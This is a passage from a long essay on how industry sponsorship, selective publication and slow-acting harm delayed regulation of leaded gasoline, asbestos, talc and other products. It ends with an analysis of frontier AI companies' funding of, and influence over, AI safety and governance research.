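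The study is persuasive because reviewers of the same subject can draw on the same published evidence, so chance results in experiments can't explain the difference. But it doesn't show whether the money changed the authors' minds or the companies picked authors who already agreed with them. Philip Morris influenced the text of at least one review. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how its executives persuaded the author to weaken his finding that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for cot death. The published review disclosed the funding but not how much the company had shaped the text.

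Passive smoking is an extreme case. In an analysis of 37 studies of drug research, cited in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, the odds ratio for a conclusion favouring the sponsor was 3.6. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that sponsored drug trials do at least as well as independent ones on standard quality checks. So the bias in drug research probably comes mostly from choices those checks don't cover, such as which question to ask, what to compare a drug with, and which results to publish.

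### Choosing the question

In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed research on how sponsors influence the questions that scientists study. They found 36 relevant articles, which University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises:

- In 19 articles, researchers compared the topics of sponsored and other studies. Sponsors tended to favour topics that could lead to something they could sell. Medical companies paid for research on drugs and devices, and food companies for research on single nutrients instead of whole diets.
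- Seven articles used internal papers from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The papers showed companies planning research that would support their positions on policy and protect them from lawsuits.
- Ten articles reported what scientists themselves said. Scientists disagreed about whether industry should help set research topics, and those who accepted its money tended to be more favourable.

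The 19 comparisons are the least surprising evidence, since a drug company will naturally study drugs, and this does no harm if somebody else pays for research on diet and exercise. The internal papers are more troubling because they show companies choosing research questions to draw attention away from others. According to *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, the sugar industry paid for work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, when researchers might instead have studied how to get people to eat less sugar.

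Sponsorship can shift the evidence even when the research is excellent. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that the tobacco industry supported W. C. Hueper, a government scientist who studied asbestos and cancer. His findings were correct, and they helped cigarette makers by pointing to another cause of lung cancer. An asbestos company would have had reason not to fund him, because the same findings implicated its product.

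Robert Kehoe's experiments are a less deliberate example, because studying healthy men could not have shown whether lead made children slower to learn.

### Publishing only the useful results

Suppose ten independent studies test a harmful product. Eight find the harm and two miss it by chance. The manufacturer then pays for forty honest studies of the same kind, each with a 20% chance of missing the harm. On average, 32 find it and eight don't, and the manufacturer publishes only the eight that don't.

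| Studies | Find harm | Find no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 2 |
| Sponsored and published | 0 | 8 |
| **All published** | **8** | **10** |
| Sponsored and unpublished | 32 | 0 |
| **All conducted** | **40** | **10** |

A reader who counts the published studies will conclude that the evidence leans slightly towards safety, although 80% of all the studies found harm. Nobody has invented any data, and a careful referee would find nothing wrong with any of the eight sponsored papers. The reader is misled because the other 32 sponsored studies were not published.

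Weatherall and colleagues studied this kind of selection with computer simulations. In their model, scientists choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B is less familiar and succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know it is better. Each scientist tries whichever action looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Policy makers in the model start out doubting B, do no experiments and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist tries to convince the policy makers that A is better.

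In one version, the propagandist runs experiments and, like the manufacturer in the example, publishes only those that favour A. In another, the propagandist runs no experiments and passes on only those results from other scientists that favour A. The tobacco industry did something similar in 1954, when it sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and officials.

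A calculation based on the model shows how passing on real results can mislead. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time, and policy makers are trying to decide whether its success rate is 55% or 45%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. If ten scientists each try B ten times, they will average 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so hearing from one scientist adds, on average, one net success to the policy makers' evidence. But about 26% of studies this small will have more failures than successes. On average, two or three of the ten scientists will get such a result, and together their results would add about eight net failures.

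The propagandist sends those results to everyone. A policy maker who listens to only seven of the ten scientists hears evidence worth about seven net successes from them and eight net failures from the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong answer. Part of the effect comes from counting the same study twice. If policy makers recognise repeats, listening to five of the ten scientists is enough, on average, to move them towards the truth.

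Small studies help the propagandist most. With 100 trials per study instead of ten, about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand would. Weatherall and colleagues therefore find that a sponsor with a fixed budget should split it into the smallest studies that others will accept. Public funders, by contrast, are advised to pay for a few large studies. Adding scientists can make things worse if policy makers don't listen to more of them, because each extra scientist produces more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

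Large effects are harder to hide than small ones. Few honestly conducted studies would have missed the excess of lung cancer that Richard Doll found among long-serving asbestos workers, but a study of ordinary size could easily have missed the IQ difference between Herbert Needleman's two groups of children.

The simulations show that selection can work, but they don't show that it explains any particular delay. The policy makers in the model never suspect the propagandist, whereas real officials can ask who paid for a study and give sponsored ones less weight. The model also assumes plenty of independent research for a sponsor to counter, which was true of tobacco but not of lead before the 1960s. The asbestos companies did not need forty experiments, because deleting a paragraph from one report was enough.

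### Funding scientists who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a way to bias a field without hiding anything. Its example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which often come before a heart attack. In the late 1970s, some researchers judged the drugs by whether they made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks. A more cautious group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and cost far more.

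Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. With that money they published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard. When one of them, Roger Winkle, noticed possibly deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

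The researchers who used the quick measure believed in it before any company paid them, and some helped run the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field by changing who had influence in it, without corrupting anyone.

They tested the idea with a simulated community of 20 scientists. The drug works for 45% of patients, while doing nothing works for 50%, but each scientist's method makes the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. A company gives extra money to scientists whose methods put the drug's success rate above a threshold, such as 48%, which lets them run more trials. From time to time, a newcomer replaces one of the scientists and copies the method of another. Scientists who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

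Suppose all 20 scientists run 75 trials each and the company pays five of them to run another 100 each. Before the payment, the five have a 25% chance of training the next newcomer. Afterwards they run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials, so their chance rises to 44%. Over many rounds their method spreads, and in the simulations even modest funding made the community much more likely to settle on the drug. If all the scientists use the same method, the company has nothing to select between and the effect disappears.

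Public money doesn't necessarily help. When a public agency in the model funded the most productive scientists, it made the bias worse, because company money had made the scientists the company favoured more productive. The agency did better when it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, since scientists often fail to disclose who pays them. They also object that no company could know in advance how favourable each scientist's method would be. But in their own model, where the company had to learn this from experience, the company still misled the community. Handing out grants at random counteracted the bias. A pure lottery would also fund weak proposals, so a funder would probably want to screen them for quality first.

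This model fits the lead industry better than selective publication does. Company money expanded Kehoe's laboratory, and the people it trained spread his methods. There is no sign that General Motors first hired Kehoe for views he already held, but once his methods produced reassuring results, the industry kept paying for more of them. The same could happen in AI safety research, much of which AI companies fund.

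### The Lancet retracts a commentary on talc

Talc and asbestos often form in the same rock, so talc can contain asbestos fibres. In the 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered requiring tests for asbestos in cosmetic talc. In 1977 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published an unsigned commentary that argued against the requirement, and cosmetics companies ended up doing the testing themselves. On 25 March 2026 the journal retracted the commentary.

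The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz had discovered that the commentary's author was Francis Roe, a cancer researcher and paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, which made talc baby powder. In a 1977 letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *The Lancet retracts half-century-old unsigned commentary on talc for undisclosed industry ties*, Roe told the company's director of medical affairs, "I think I have met your two points". *The Lancet*'s present editors called his conflict of interest "a clear breach of publishing ethics" and said their predecessors would not have published the piece if they had known about it.

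Johnson & Johnson (2026) rejects this, saying that Roe approached the company himself, that it did not pay him for his views, and that he defended them in a signed letter to *The Lancet* in 1979. It says the commentary was one of many inputs to the debate and did not replace the FDA's own judgement. The company also argues that there were no rules on disclosing conflicts of interest in 1977 and that unsigned opinion pieces were common, according to Personal Care Insights' *J&J caught between dropped cosmetic talc damages and retracted Lancet safety article*.

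The company's point about disclosure rules has some force, because the editors admit that they lack a complete record of the journal's old policies, so "clear breach" may be a little too strong. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article adds that a 1997 piece in *The Lancet* still argued against disclosing conflicts of interest to readers. But the company's reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that doctors would have taken an unsigned commentary for the journal's own opinion and could not have known that a talc producer had commented on the draft. The 1979 letter is also a weak defence. In it, Roe called the commentary "balanced" and disclosed that he advised a cosmetics trade association, but the commentary was still anonymous at the time.

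Rosner (2026) compares the case to Emery Hayhurst's unsigned editorial on leaded gasoline. When Rosner and Markowitz exposed Hayhurst in 1985, the *American Journal of Public Health* published an editorial that amounted to an apology. Rosner is less careful about talc when he says that ovarian cancer lawsuits have proved the commentary wrong, because a lawsuit does not by itself prove its claim.

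Court results have been mixed. In a mesothelioma case, a California judge upheld a $16 million award because there was substantial evidence that Johnson & Johnson's talc had caused the cancer, but she threw out $950 million in punitive damages for lack of evidence that the company had knowingly hidden the risk. In July 2026 the company agreed to pay US$5.5 billion to settle about 69,000 claims, most of them over ovarian cancer, while denying that its talc caused the disease. The Straits Times' *Johnson & Johnson announces $7 billion settlement of talc lawsuits* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

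### Hindsight, fire safety and paid historians

Some historians and company lawyers think much of this history uses what scientists learned later to judge the past. The objection works well against strong readings of the 1898 factory report on asbestos, and it also works against the idea that only companies knew about the risks. According to Schachtman Law, the insulators' union magazine ran a story on the risks of asbestos in 1930 and printed a full-page picture of the grim reaper in 1961 to urge members to wear respirators.

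David Ozonoff, who wrote the 1985 editorial, answered that people in the 1920s knew enough about lead to take effective precautions. That is true for factories but much less clear for traffic exhaust. The hindsight objection is weakest where companies left a written record of what they knew, as the Saranac sponsors did.

Defenders of asbestos also point out that it prevented fires and burns. In 1936 Alice Hamilton, who had opposed leaded gasoline, wrote about both the risks and the benefits of asbestos in a labour journal. Death certificates don't record the deaths that fire prevention averted, so a history based on medical records and company letters will tend to undercount the benefits.

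This is a good reason why a navy at war might have chosen asbestos for its engine rooms, but a poor reason for using it in water pipes. It does not justify withholding research, because people who had to weigh the risk of fire against the risk of cancer needed to know how large the cancer risk was.

Payment for testimony is a problem on both sides. Rosner and Markowitz have testified for people suing talc and asbestos companies, and defence lawyers have confronted Rosner with the *Lancet* commentary four or five times in recent years. Retracting the commentary helps the plaintiffs' side, which pays them. Nathan Schachtman, who defends companies in such cases, told Retraction Watch that he suspected a public relations strategy and that no court would give much weight to an editorial that old.

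American law makes this conflict hard to avoid. Since *Borel*, a manufacturer has had to know what an expert in its field would know. Companies respond with the "state of the art" defence, arguing that they acted reasonably given the science of the time. A jury may then have to decide what experts knew in 1950, and each side can hire a historian to explain it.

Schachtman also accuses the workers' side of tactics that would fit Legg and colleagues' list. He writes that Irving Selikoff never published a 1984 study of submarine builders in a medical journal, and that the study did not show the large risks Selikoff usually reported. He also writes that in 1979 Barry Castleman, who often testifies for asbestos victims, urged Selikoff to try to keep companies from finding out what union members had known about the danger. These accusations come from an opponent and don't undermine Selikoff's published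 counts of deaths. But if the account of the 1984 study is right, Selikoff did on a small scale what the manufacturer does in the forty-study example.

The best protection against a paid historian's bias is the archive. The wording of Roe's letter is the same no matter who paid the people who found it, and the company can publish other letters that put it in a better light. Readers have a harder time correcting for documents that never reached an archive, because most of the archived papers came from lawsuits, in which lawyers decided what to request.

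## How much of the delay was due to slow-acting harm

Leaded gasoline and asbestos would have been hard to regulate even if every company had been honest, because doctors and officials could easily miss most of the damage. If that difficulty explains much of the delay, historians can blame less of it on sponsored research and agenda control.

People often call both harms slow, but that word covers four separate features, and the two products did not share all of them:

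| Feature | Lead from gasoline | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Long latency | Partly: a few years for children's learning, longer for heart disease | Yes, usually decades |
| Small effects spread over many people | Yes | Not among workers, where some died and others stayed well |
| No unexposed group left to compare | Yes | No, since workers breathed far more than the public |
| Several possible causes | Yes | Yes for lung cancer, hardly at all for mesothelioma |

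Asbestos is the clearer case of latency. Baur (2018), in *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, reports that workers fell ill about 38 years after first exposure, at an average age of 67. Lead affects children much sooner. Herbert Needleman measured the effect in seven-year-olds, within a few years of their swallowing the lead. The harm was hard to see mainly because each child lost only a few IQ points.

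Asbestos workers faced a much larger individual risk. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) estimated that a man who became an insulator at 20 had about a 15% chance of dying of mesothelioma before age 80. A family and a doctor would notice each of those deaths.

Researchers also had a good comparison group for asbestos. Many workers breathed at least a thousand times as much of it as the public, so Richard Doll and Irving Selikoff could compare them with everyone else, even though practically no populated place has air free of asbestos fibres, according to Furuya and colleagues. Researchers had no such group for lead, because nearly all American children had a lot of lead in their bodies.

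### When a disease has several causes

A study of about 12,600 Italian asbestos-cement workers shows how much a competing cause can hide. Luberto, Ferrante and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative asbestos exposure and mortality from asbestos related diseases*, compared the workers' deaths with regional death rates:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Expected | Extra deaths | Share due to asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
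| Cancer of the lung's lining | 394 | 15.5 | about 380 | 96% |
| Lung cancer | 858 | 513 | about 345 | 40% |

The numbers of extra deaths are similar, but a doctor who saw one of these workers with lung cancer would usually have been right to think the worker would have developed it anyway.

This affects compensation too. Germany generally adds a disease to its list of occupational diseases only if the work at least doubles the risk, because below that point most cases would have occurred without the exposure. Asbestos caused two in five of the Italian workers' lung cancers, but a group with their average risk would not meet that threshold. According to Baur, German authorities accept about 80% of reported mesotheliomas as occupational, but only about 20% of reported lung cancers.

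Lead was also hard to trace to its source, and the industry made use of this. In 1974 a paper from the Ethyl Corporation concluded that nearly all the lead in dirt around houses came from paint. Mielke and his colleagues then tested garden soil across Baltimore and found that the high readings clustered in the inner city, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance. Traffic could explain the pattern, but so could paint, because city centres also have more old painted houses. Mielke ran a better test in Minnesota in the 1980s, comparing soil lead with children's blood lead in the same neighbourhoods. The link remained strong after he accounted for traffic and the age of the homes.

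### The arithmetic of mesothelioma

Mesothelioma deaths follow a regular pattern that shows how late the evidence of harm arrives. Peto and colleagues analysed 236 mesothelioma deaths among North American insulators and found that the death rate rose with roughly the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure. Age at first exposure made little or no difference to this rate. Starting young was more dangerous only because it left more years for the disease to develop, and insulators who started at 40 had a lifetime risk of about 3%.

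EPA adopted a version of this model in 1986. Berman and Crump (2008), in *Update of Potency Factors for Asbestos-Related Lung Cancer and Mesothelioma*, explain how it works. Each year's fibres add nothing to the risk for ten years, after which their contribution grows with the square of time. Adding up the contributions from all the years of exposure gives a difference between two cubes:

$$I = K \cdot f \cdot \left[(t-10)^3 - (t-10-d)^3\right]$$

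Here $I$ is the yearly death rate, $f$ is the number of fibres per cubic centimetre of air, $t$ is the years since first exposure and $d$ is the years of exposure. $K$ measures how dangerous the type of asbestos is. Each cubed term counts as zero until its bracket is positive. Vernez, Duperrex and colleagues (2019) give the same formula in *Exposure to Amosite-Containing Ceiling Boards in a Public School in Switzerland*. They describe the relation between fibre level and risk as exponential, but in the equation risk is proportional to fibre level.

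For someone who works with asbestos for 20 years, the rate at year 20 is proportional to 10³, or 1,000. At year 40 it is 30³ − 10³, or 26,000, and at year 50 it is 40³ − 20³, or 56,000. Adding up the rates over time gives the share of cases that have appeared, if we ignore deaths from other causes:

| Years since first exposure | Relative yearly rate | Share of the cases due by year 50 |
|---|---|---|
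| 20 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 8,000 | 7% |
| 40 | 26,000 | 33% |
| 50 | 56,000 | 100% |

Suppose 1,000 people start work in air with five fibres of brown asbestos per cubic centimetre, the American limit in the early 1970s, and stay for 20 years. With the value of $K$ that Vernez and colleagues used for brown asbestos, the formula predicts about half a death from mesothelioma by year 20 and about 110 by year 50. An honest and careful company doctor would probably not have seen a case by year 20.

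*Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* (Berry, Reid and colleagues, 2012) reports on 6,908 people who worked between 1943 and 1966 for the company that mined blue asbestos at Wittenoom, Western Australia. When the mine closed in 1966, the records contained one mesothelioma. The next appeared in 1969, and by the end of 2008 there were 329.

The model fits the Wittenoom figures poorly in both the early and late years. Fifteen of the 329 cases, or nearly 5%, appeared within 20 years of first exposure. Most of these people had worked at the mine for less than a year, and for such short exposures the formula predicts that about 1.4% of cases appear by year 20. Later, the death rate seemed to level off after 40 to 50 years. A simple power model predicted 509 deaths among the men by 2008, but only 302 occurred. A model in which the lungs gradually clear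 the fibres predicted 297.

Berman and Crump had found no such levelling in Wittenoom data that ended in 2000, but the longer follow-up is better evidence. Luberto and colleagues also saw levelling in Italy for cancer of the lung's lining. The levelling makes little difference to the main point, because if the rate in the example stops rising at year 40, the share of cases visible by year 20 rises only from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

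Berman and Crump also question whether risk is proportional to fibre level. At Wittenoom, people exposed to ten times as much dust had only about three times the risk. Errors in the old dust measurements could explain some of this. If the pattern is real, low exposures are more dangerous than the formula implies.

Early data also understate latency, because only the quickest cases have had time to appear. *Epidemiology and Clinical Aspects of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma* reports that average latency in Western Australia's mesothelioma registry rose from 26 years for cases diagnosed between 1960 and 1979 to 52 years for those diagnosed between 2010 and 2019. An official who relied on the first figure would have predicted the end of the epidemic decades too early.

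### Who pays for late harm

Latency also lets some people profit from a product and leave others to pay for its damage. A manager who ran the example factory for its first 20 years would have retired before the costs arrived. Shareholders could have sold at a price that did not reflect those costs.

Furuya and colleagues associate one death with 20 tonnes of asbestos, which would sell for about $7,600 at the price they give for asbestos powder in Asia, about $0.38 a kilogram. The European Commission values a cancer death at €4 million. Treating a euro as worth about a dollar, a seller who expected to pay that sum 40 years later would lose money unless it discounted the future at more than about 17% a year. Few companies would use such a high rate, so latency alone doesn't make the sale worthwhile, and the seller must also expect somebody else to pay.

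Because asbestos took decades to cause disease, the cost often fell on people other than those who had profited. Members of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, had sold policies to American companies decades before the asbestos claims came in. Each group of members normally closed its accounts after three years by paying the next year's group to take over any remaining liabilities. People who joined in the 1970s and 1980s therefore became responsible for policies that earlier members had sold and profited from. Asbestos was one of the main causes of losses that ran to billions of pounds, and in 1996 Lloyd's moved its old liabilities into a separate company.

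In Germany, recognised asbestos diseases still cost more than €500 million a year when Baur wrote, about 25 years after the country banned asbestos. More than 80% of that went on pensions for victims and their families. German employers fund the insurance that covers these costs, so companies that never used asbestos may be helping to pay for the harm caused by those that did.

Latency also gives later managers a reason to stay silent. Suppose a new director of the example factory learns the truth in year 20. Closing the factory would protect future recruits, but it would not prevent the 110 deaths among people who have already breathed the dust, and admitting the danger could bring lawsuits over all of them. The longer a company has sold such a product, the more an admission costs, even if the present managers did nothing wrong. *First and subsequent asbestos exposures in relation to mesothelioma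 and lung cancer* describes an Italian factory where exposure ended in 1984, but 31 of the 68 mesothelioma deaths up to 2004 came after 1996.

Most of the harm from leaded gasoline fell on children, parents and schools while it was still in use, mostly without their knowing. Some of the harm came later, because lead stays in city soil. Mielke found that soil lead and children's blood lead both fell in New Orleans in the decade after Hurricane Katrina, which covered much of the city with cleaner sediment in 2005. Rebuilding and changes in who lived there may have contributed, but the result suggests old dust was still reaching children long after leaded gasoline was gone.

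### What slow harm cannot explain

Germany's government recognised the danger of asbestos unusually early. It listed asbestosis as an occupational disease in 1936 and lung cancer from asbestos in 1942. Yet after the war, consumption rose to about 260,000 tonnes a year by the 1970s, and Germany did not ban asbestos until 1993, 51 years after its government had accepted the link with lung cancer. This suggests that ignorance was not the main cause of delay.

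Baur, who has campaigned against asbestos for years, blames the industry. Companies paid the Federal Health Agency 2.5 million marks for research, and their trade association warned ministries that a ban would endanger the economy. He also reports that some trade unions opposed restrictions because their members feared for their jobs. Both explanations are about economic interests, and neither depends on anyone being unaware of the disease.

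Latency still mattered in Germany, though less obviously. Officials knew that asbestos could kill, but the people who would die from exposure during the post-war boom were still healthy. Governments find it much easier to ignore predicted deaths than people who are already ill. Baur dates serious state action to the 1980s, when many more patients were appearing.

Latency explains the delay over asbestos and cancer well until about 1955, when Doll published his Rochdale study, but poorly after 1964, when Selikoff reported on insulation workers. World consumption still kept growing until 1980. Asbestosis needs a separate judgement, because British inspectors had measured its prevalence among asbestos workers by 1930.

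Slow-acting harm explains less of the delay over lead than people tend to assume. Scientists could not measure small amounts of lead before the 1940s, but a well-funded researcher could probably have done a study like Needleman's in the 1950s, even if a less precise one. Needleman's method required milk teeth, a reliable lead test, psychological tests and money, but not decades of waiting. The lead industry funded most of the research in the 1950s, and it did not fund a study of this kind. A reasonable guess is that the difficulty of measuring the harm caused most of the delay up to about 1950, and that the industry's control over the research agenda caused much of the delay from then until the 1970s.

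### Four contrasting cases

If slow harm were the whole explanation, governments would respond quickly to fast harms and late to slow ones. Four other products show that this is only partly true:

| Product | Time from use to injury | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | Days | Officials recover most of it within weeks; a new law follows in eight months |
| Thalidomide | Less than nine months | The German maker withdraws it after four years on sale |
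| CFCs | Decades | The US bans most spray-can uses four years after the first warning; a treaty follows nine years later |
| Prescription opioids | Hours for an overdose, longer for addiction | American prescriptions keep rising for 16 years |

In September 1937 an American company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture for safety. The law did not require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors to find the remaining bottles. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A reform bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, so the deaths mainly gave legislators a reason to act on an existing proposal.

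That law later limited the damage from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. When pregnant women took it in the early weeks, many of their babies were born with severely shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, so it never went on general sale in the United States. The maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, less than two weeks after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that it might be causing the birth defects. By then the drug had injured about 10,000 children worldwide.

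Thalidomide acted much faster than asbestos, but doctors also recognised the injury because it was so rare, as they did with mesothelioma. If the drug had slightly lowered the intelligence of the same number of children, it might have stayed on sale for many more years.

Bayway fits this pattern too, since its quick deaths led to bans and a temporary halt in sales.

The response to CFCs is the best evidence that people can act on a slow harm. Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded gasoline, also led the team that developed these gases, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The loss of ozone would let through more ultraviolet light and cause skin cancers decades later. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the danger was still mainly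 a prediction. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

Angrand and colleagues call CFCs the same error as leaded gasoline. The comparison is fair for how companies introduced CFCs, which were on sale for more than 40 years before anyone saw the danger. But the response to the warning was much faster than the response to leaded gasoline. Public scientists could measure ozone without the makers' help, and CFCs had no important natural source that a company could blame. A few firms made most of the supply, and there were cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans.

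DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in the 1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded gasoline. It opposed further limits for years, then announced in 1988 that it would end production. DuPont's promise meant more than Kehoe's because independent scientists were collecting the evidence on CFCs.

Opioid painkillers show the opposite combination. An overdose can kill within hours, and a blood test can usually identify the drug. Yet American opioid prescriptions rose after Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in 1996, and they kept rising until 2012, five years after Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017.

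Part of the harm was slow, because addiction usually comes before an overdose. The painkillers also relieved severe pain, so a simple ban would have hurt patients. But the company described the victims as abusers who had misused a good product, as managers at Bayway had blamed their workers. When people accept that explanation, they may not count even a quick and visible death as evidence against the product.

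Speed therefore helps, but it seems to matter less than whether people can trace the injury to the product and whether someone independent of the seller is measuring the harm. Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially since the last two were chosen because they break the expected pattern.

### How the choice of cases distorts the comparison

Lead and asbestos have the same problem on a larger scale. Historians write about these two cases because the delays were so long, so we cannot tell from them how long delays usually are or how often company tactics succeed.

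Suppose companies obstruct research on 50 of 100 dangerous products, and long delays follow for 20 of those 50 and for 5 of the other 50. Obstruction fails in 30 of 50 cases, but someone who studies only the 25 long delays will find it in 80% of them and may conclude that it nearly always works. Obstruction still does a great deal of harm, because it makes a long delay four times as likely. Nobody could calculate the failure rate or the fourfold increase from the 25 long delays alone. Anyone who uses the histories of leaded gasoline and asbestos to predict how governments will handle AI has the same problem.

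Choosing famous disasters as examples also makes early warnings look too reliable. Historians quote Yandell Henderson's prediction about lead because it came true, while few people remember the scientists who warned just as confidently about products that turned out to be safe. An official in 1925 had to judge Henderson's warning without knowing whether it would prove correct.

The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only harms that people have discovered. Researchers might never study a product that slightly raises nearly everyone's risk of a common disease after 40 years, so the longest delays may be missing from the record.

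## Frontier AI companies, research and regulation, 2021–2026

Researchers who study AI companies have far fewer private company documents to work from than historians of lead and asbestos. They rely mostly on grant lists, published papers and news reports, which show fairly well how much influence the companies have but seldom show what the companies meant to do with it.

### Who pays for the research

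*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry and looked up who had funded 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding it could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58%. When the paper also counted student fellowships and past jobs, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie to the companies.

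The 97% figure looks worse than it is. It excludes another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics but gave no public account of their funding, and if none of them had ties, the share would fall to 65%. A single internship years earlier was also enough to count as a tie. The same share of ethics researchers and other AI researchers, 58%, had a direct grant, which suggests that the companies were paying for AI research in general and not singling out their potential critics.

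Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking was persuasive because it linked authors' funding to their conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla counted only the funding, and they write that they cannot prove any intent to influence academics. They do show that Google was inconsistent in dismissing a critical campaign group's research because Oracle, a rival, paid for it, since the same reasoning would apply to research that Google pays for.

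*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies wrote 30% of the two groups' papers on generative AI but received 60% of the citations. They wrote about a third of the papers on safety and reliability, a field in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities.

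The comparison leaves out every other university, as well as charities and government laboratories, so the companies' share of all papers must be smaller. But it also leaves out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise the companies' share of citations to 63%. The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities.

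The lead industry had far more control over its field in the 1930s, when Robert Kehoe's laboratory had no rival. Anyone who distrusts the companies' research on AI safety can read hundreds of university papers instead, although many of the professors who wrote them probably have the kind of ties Abdalla and Abdalla counted. The companies' critics have sponsors too. The Omidyar Network, a foundation that campaigns on technology policy, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues. The foundation does not sell a competing product, but readers should know about its funding, just as they should have known about the union money behind Irving Selikoff's asbestos research.

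### Which questions the companies study

Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies concentrate on testing models before release and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. They say the companies neglect what happens once people are using the product. To check this, they searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk. These are the results for seven of them, with each group's share worked out from the counts:

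| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| False or invented answers | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |

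The companies published unusually little on misinformation and medicine, but a lot on false answers, which paying customers notice and complain about. Their share of the papers on persuasion and addiction was close to their share of all papers, but hardly anyone studied the subject. The two groups together wrote 22 such papers out of more than 5,000, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The search was crude, because it counted a paper as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but a better search would probably still find few papers on persuasion and addiction.

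Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the gaps, because universities haven't filled them either. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' incentives and a school of thought that treats unlikely catastrophes as more urgent than everyday harms. But they also report that academics cannot get the data, which is a simpler explanation for the universities' inaction.

### Access, publication and staff

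To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, a researcher would need to follow what thousands of people say to it over months. The companies hold those records and rarely share them. Outside researchers rely on old collections of conversations, incidents reported in the press and their own tests. AI users have no equivalent of the union whose records Selikoff used.

Outsiders can test the product itself much more easily, since anyone can question a public chatbot and publish the answers. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies use more capable models internally than they sell, and that outsiders usually cannot examine these. Universities cannot build their own for comparison either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

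The companies also say little about the data they train on. Bengio and colleagues accept that the companies have legitimate reasons for this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but note that it can also hide the use of copyrighted work.

Some limits on publishing AI research resemble the Bureau of Mines contract of 1924. According to Strauss and colleagues, academics who work with AI companies typically get very restricted access and need the company's approval to publish. Google DeepMind's public research output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company did not want to help competitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a paper for commercial reasons or to hide a danger.

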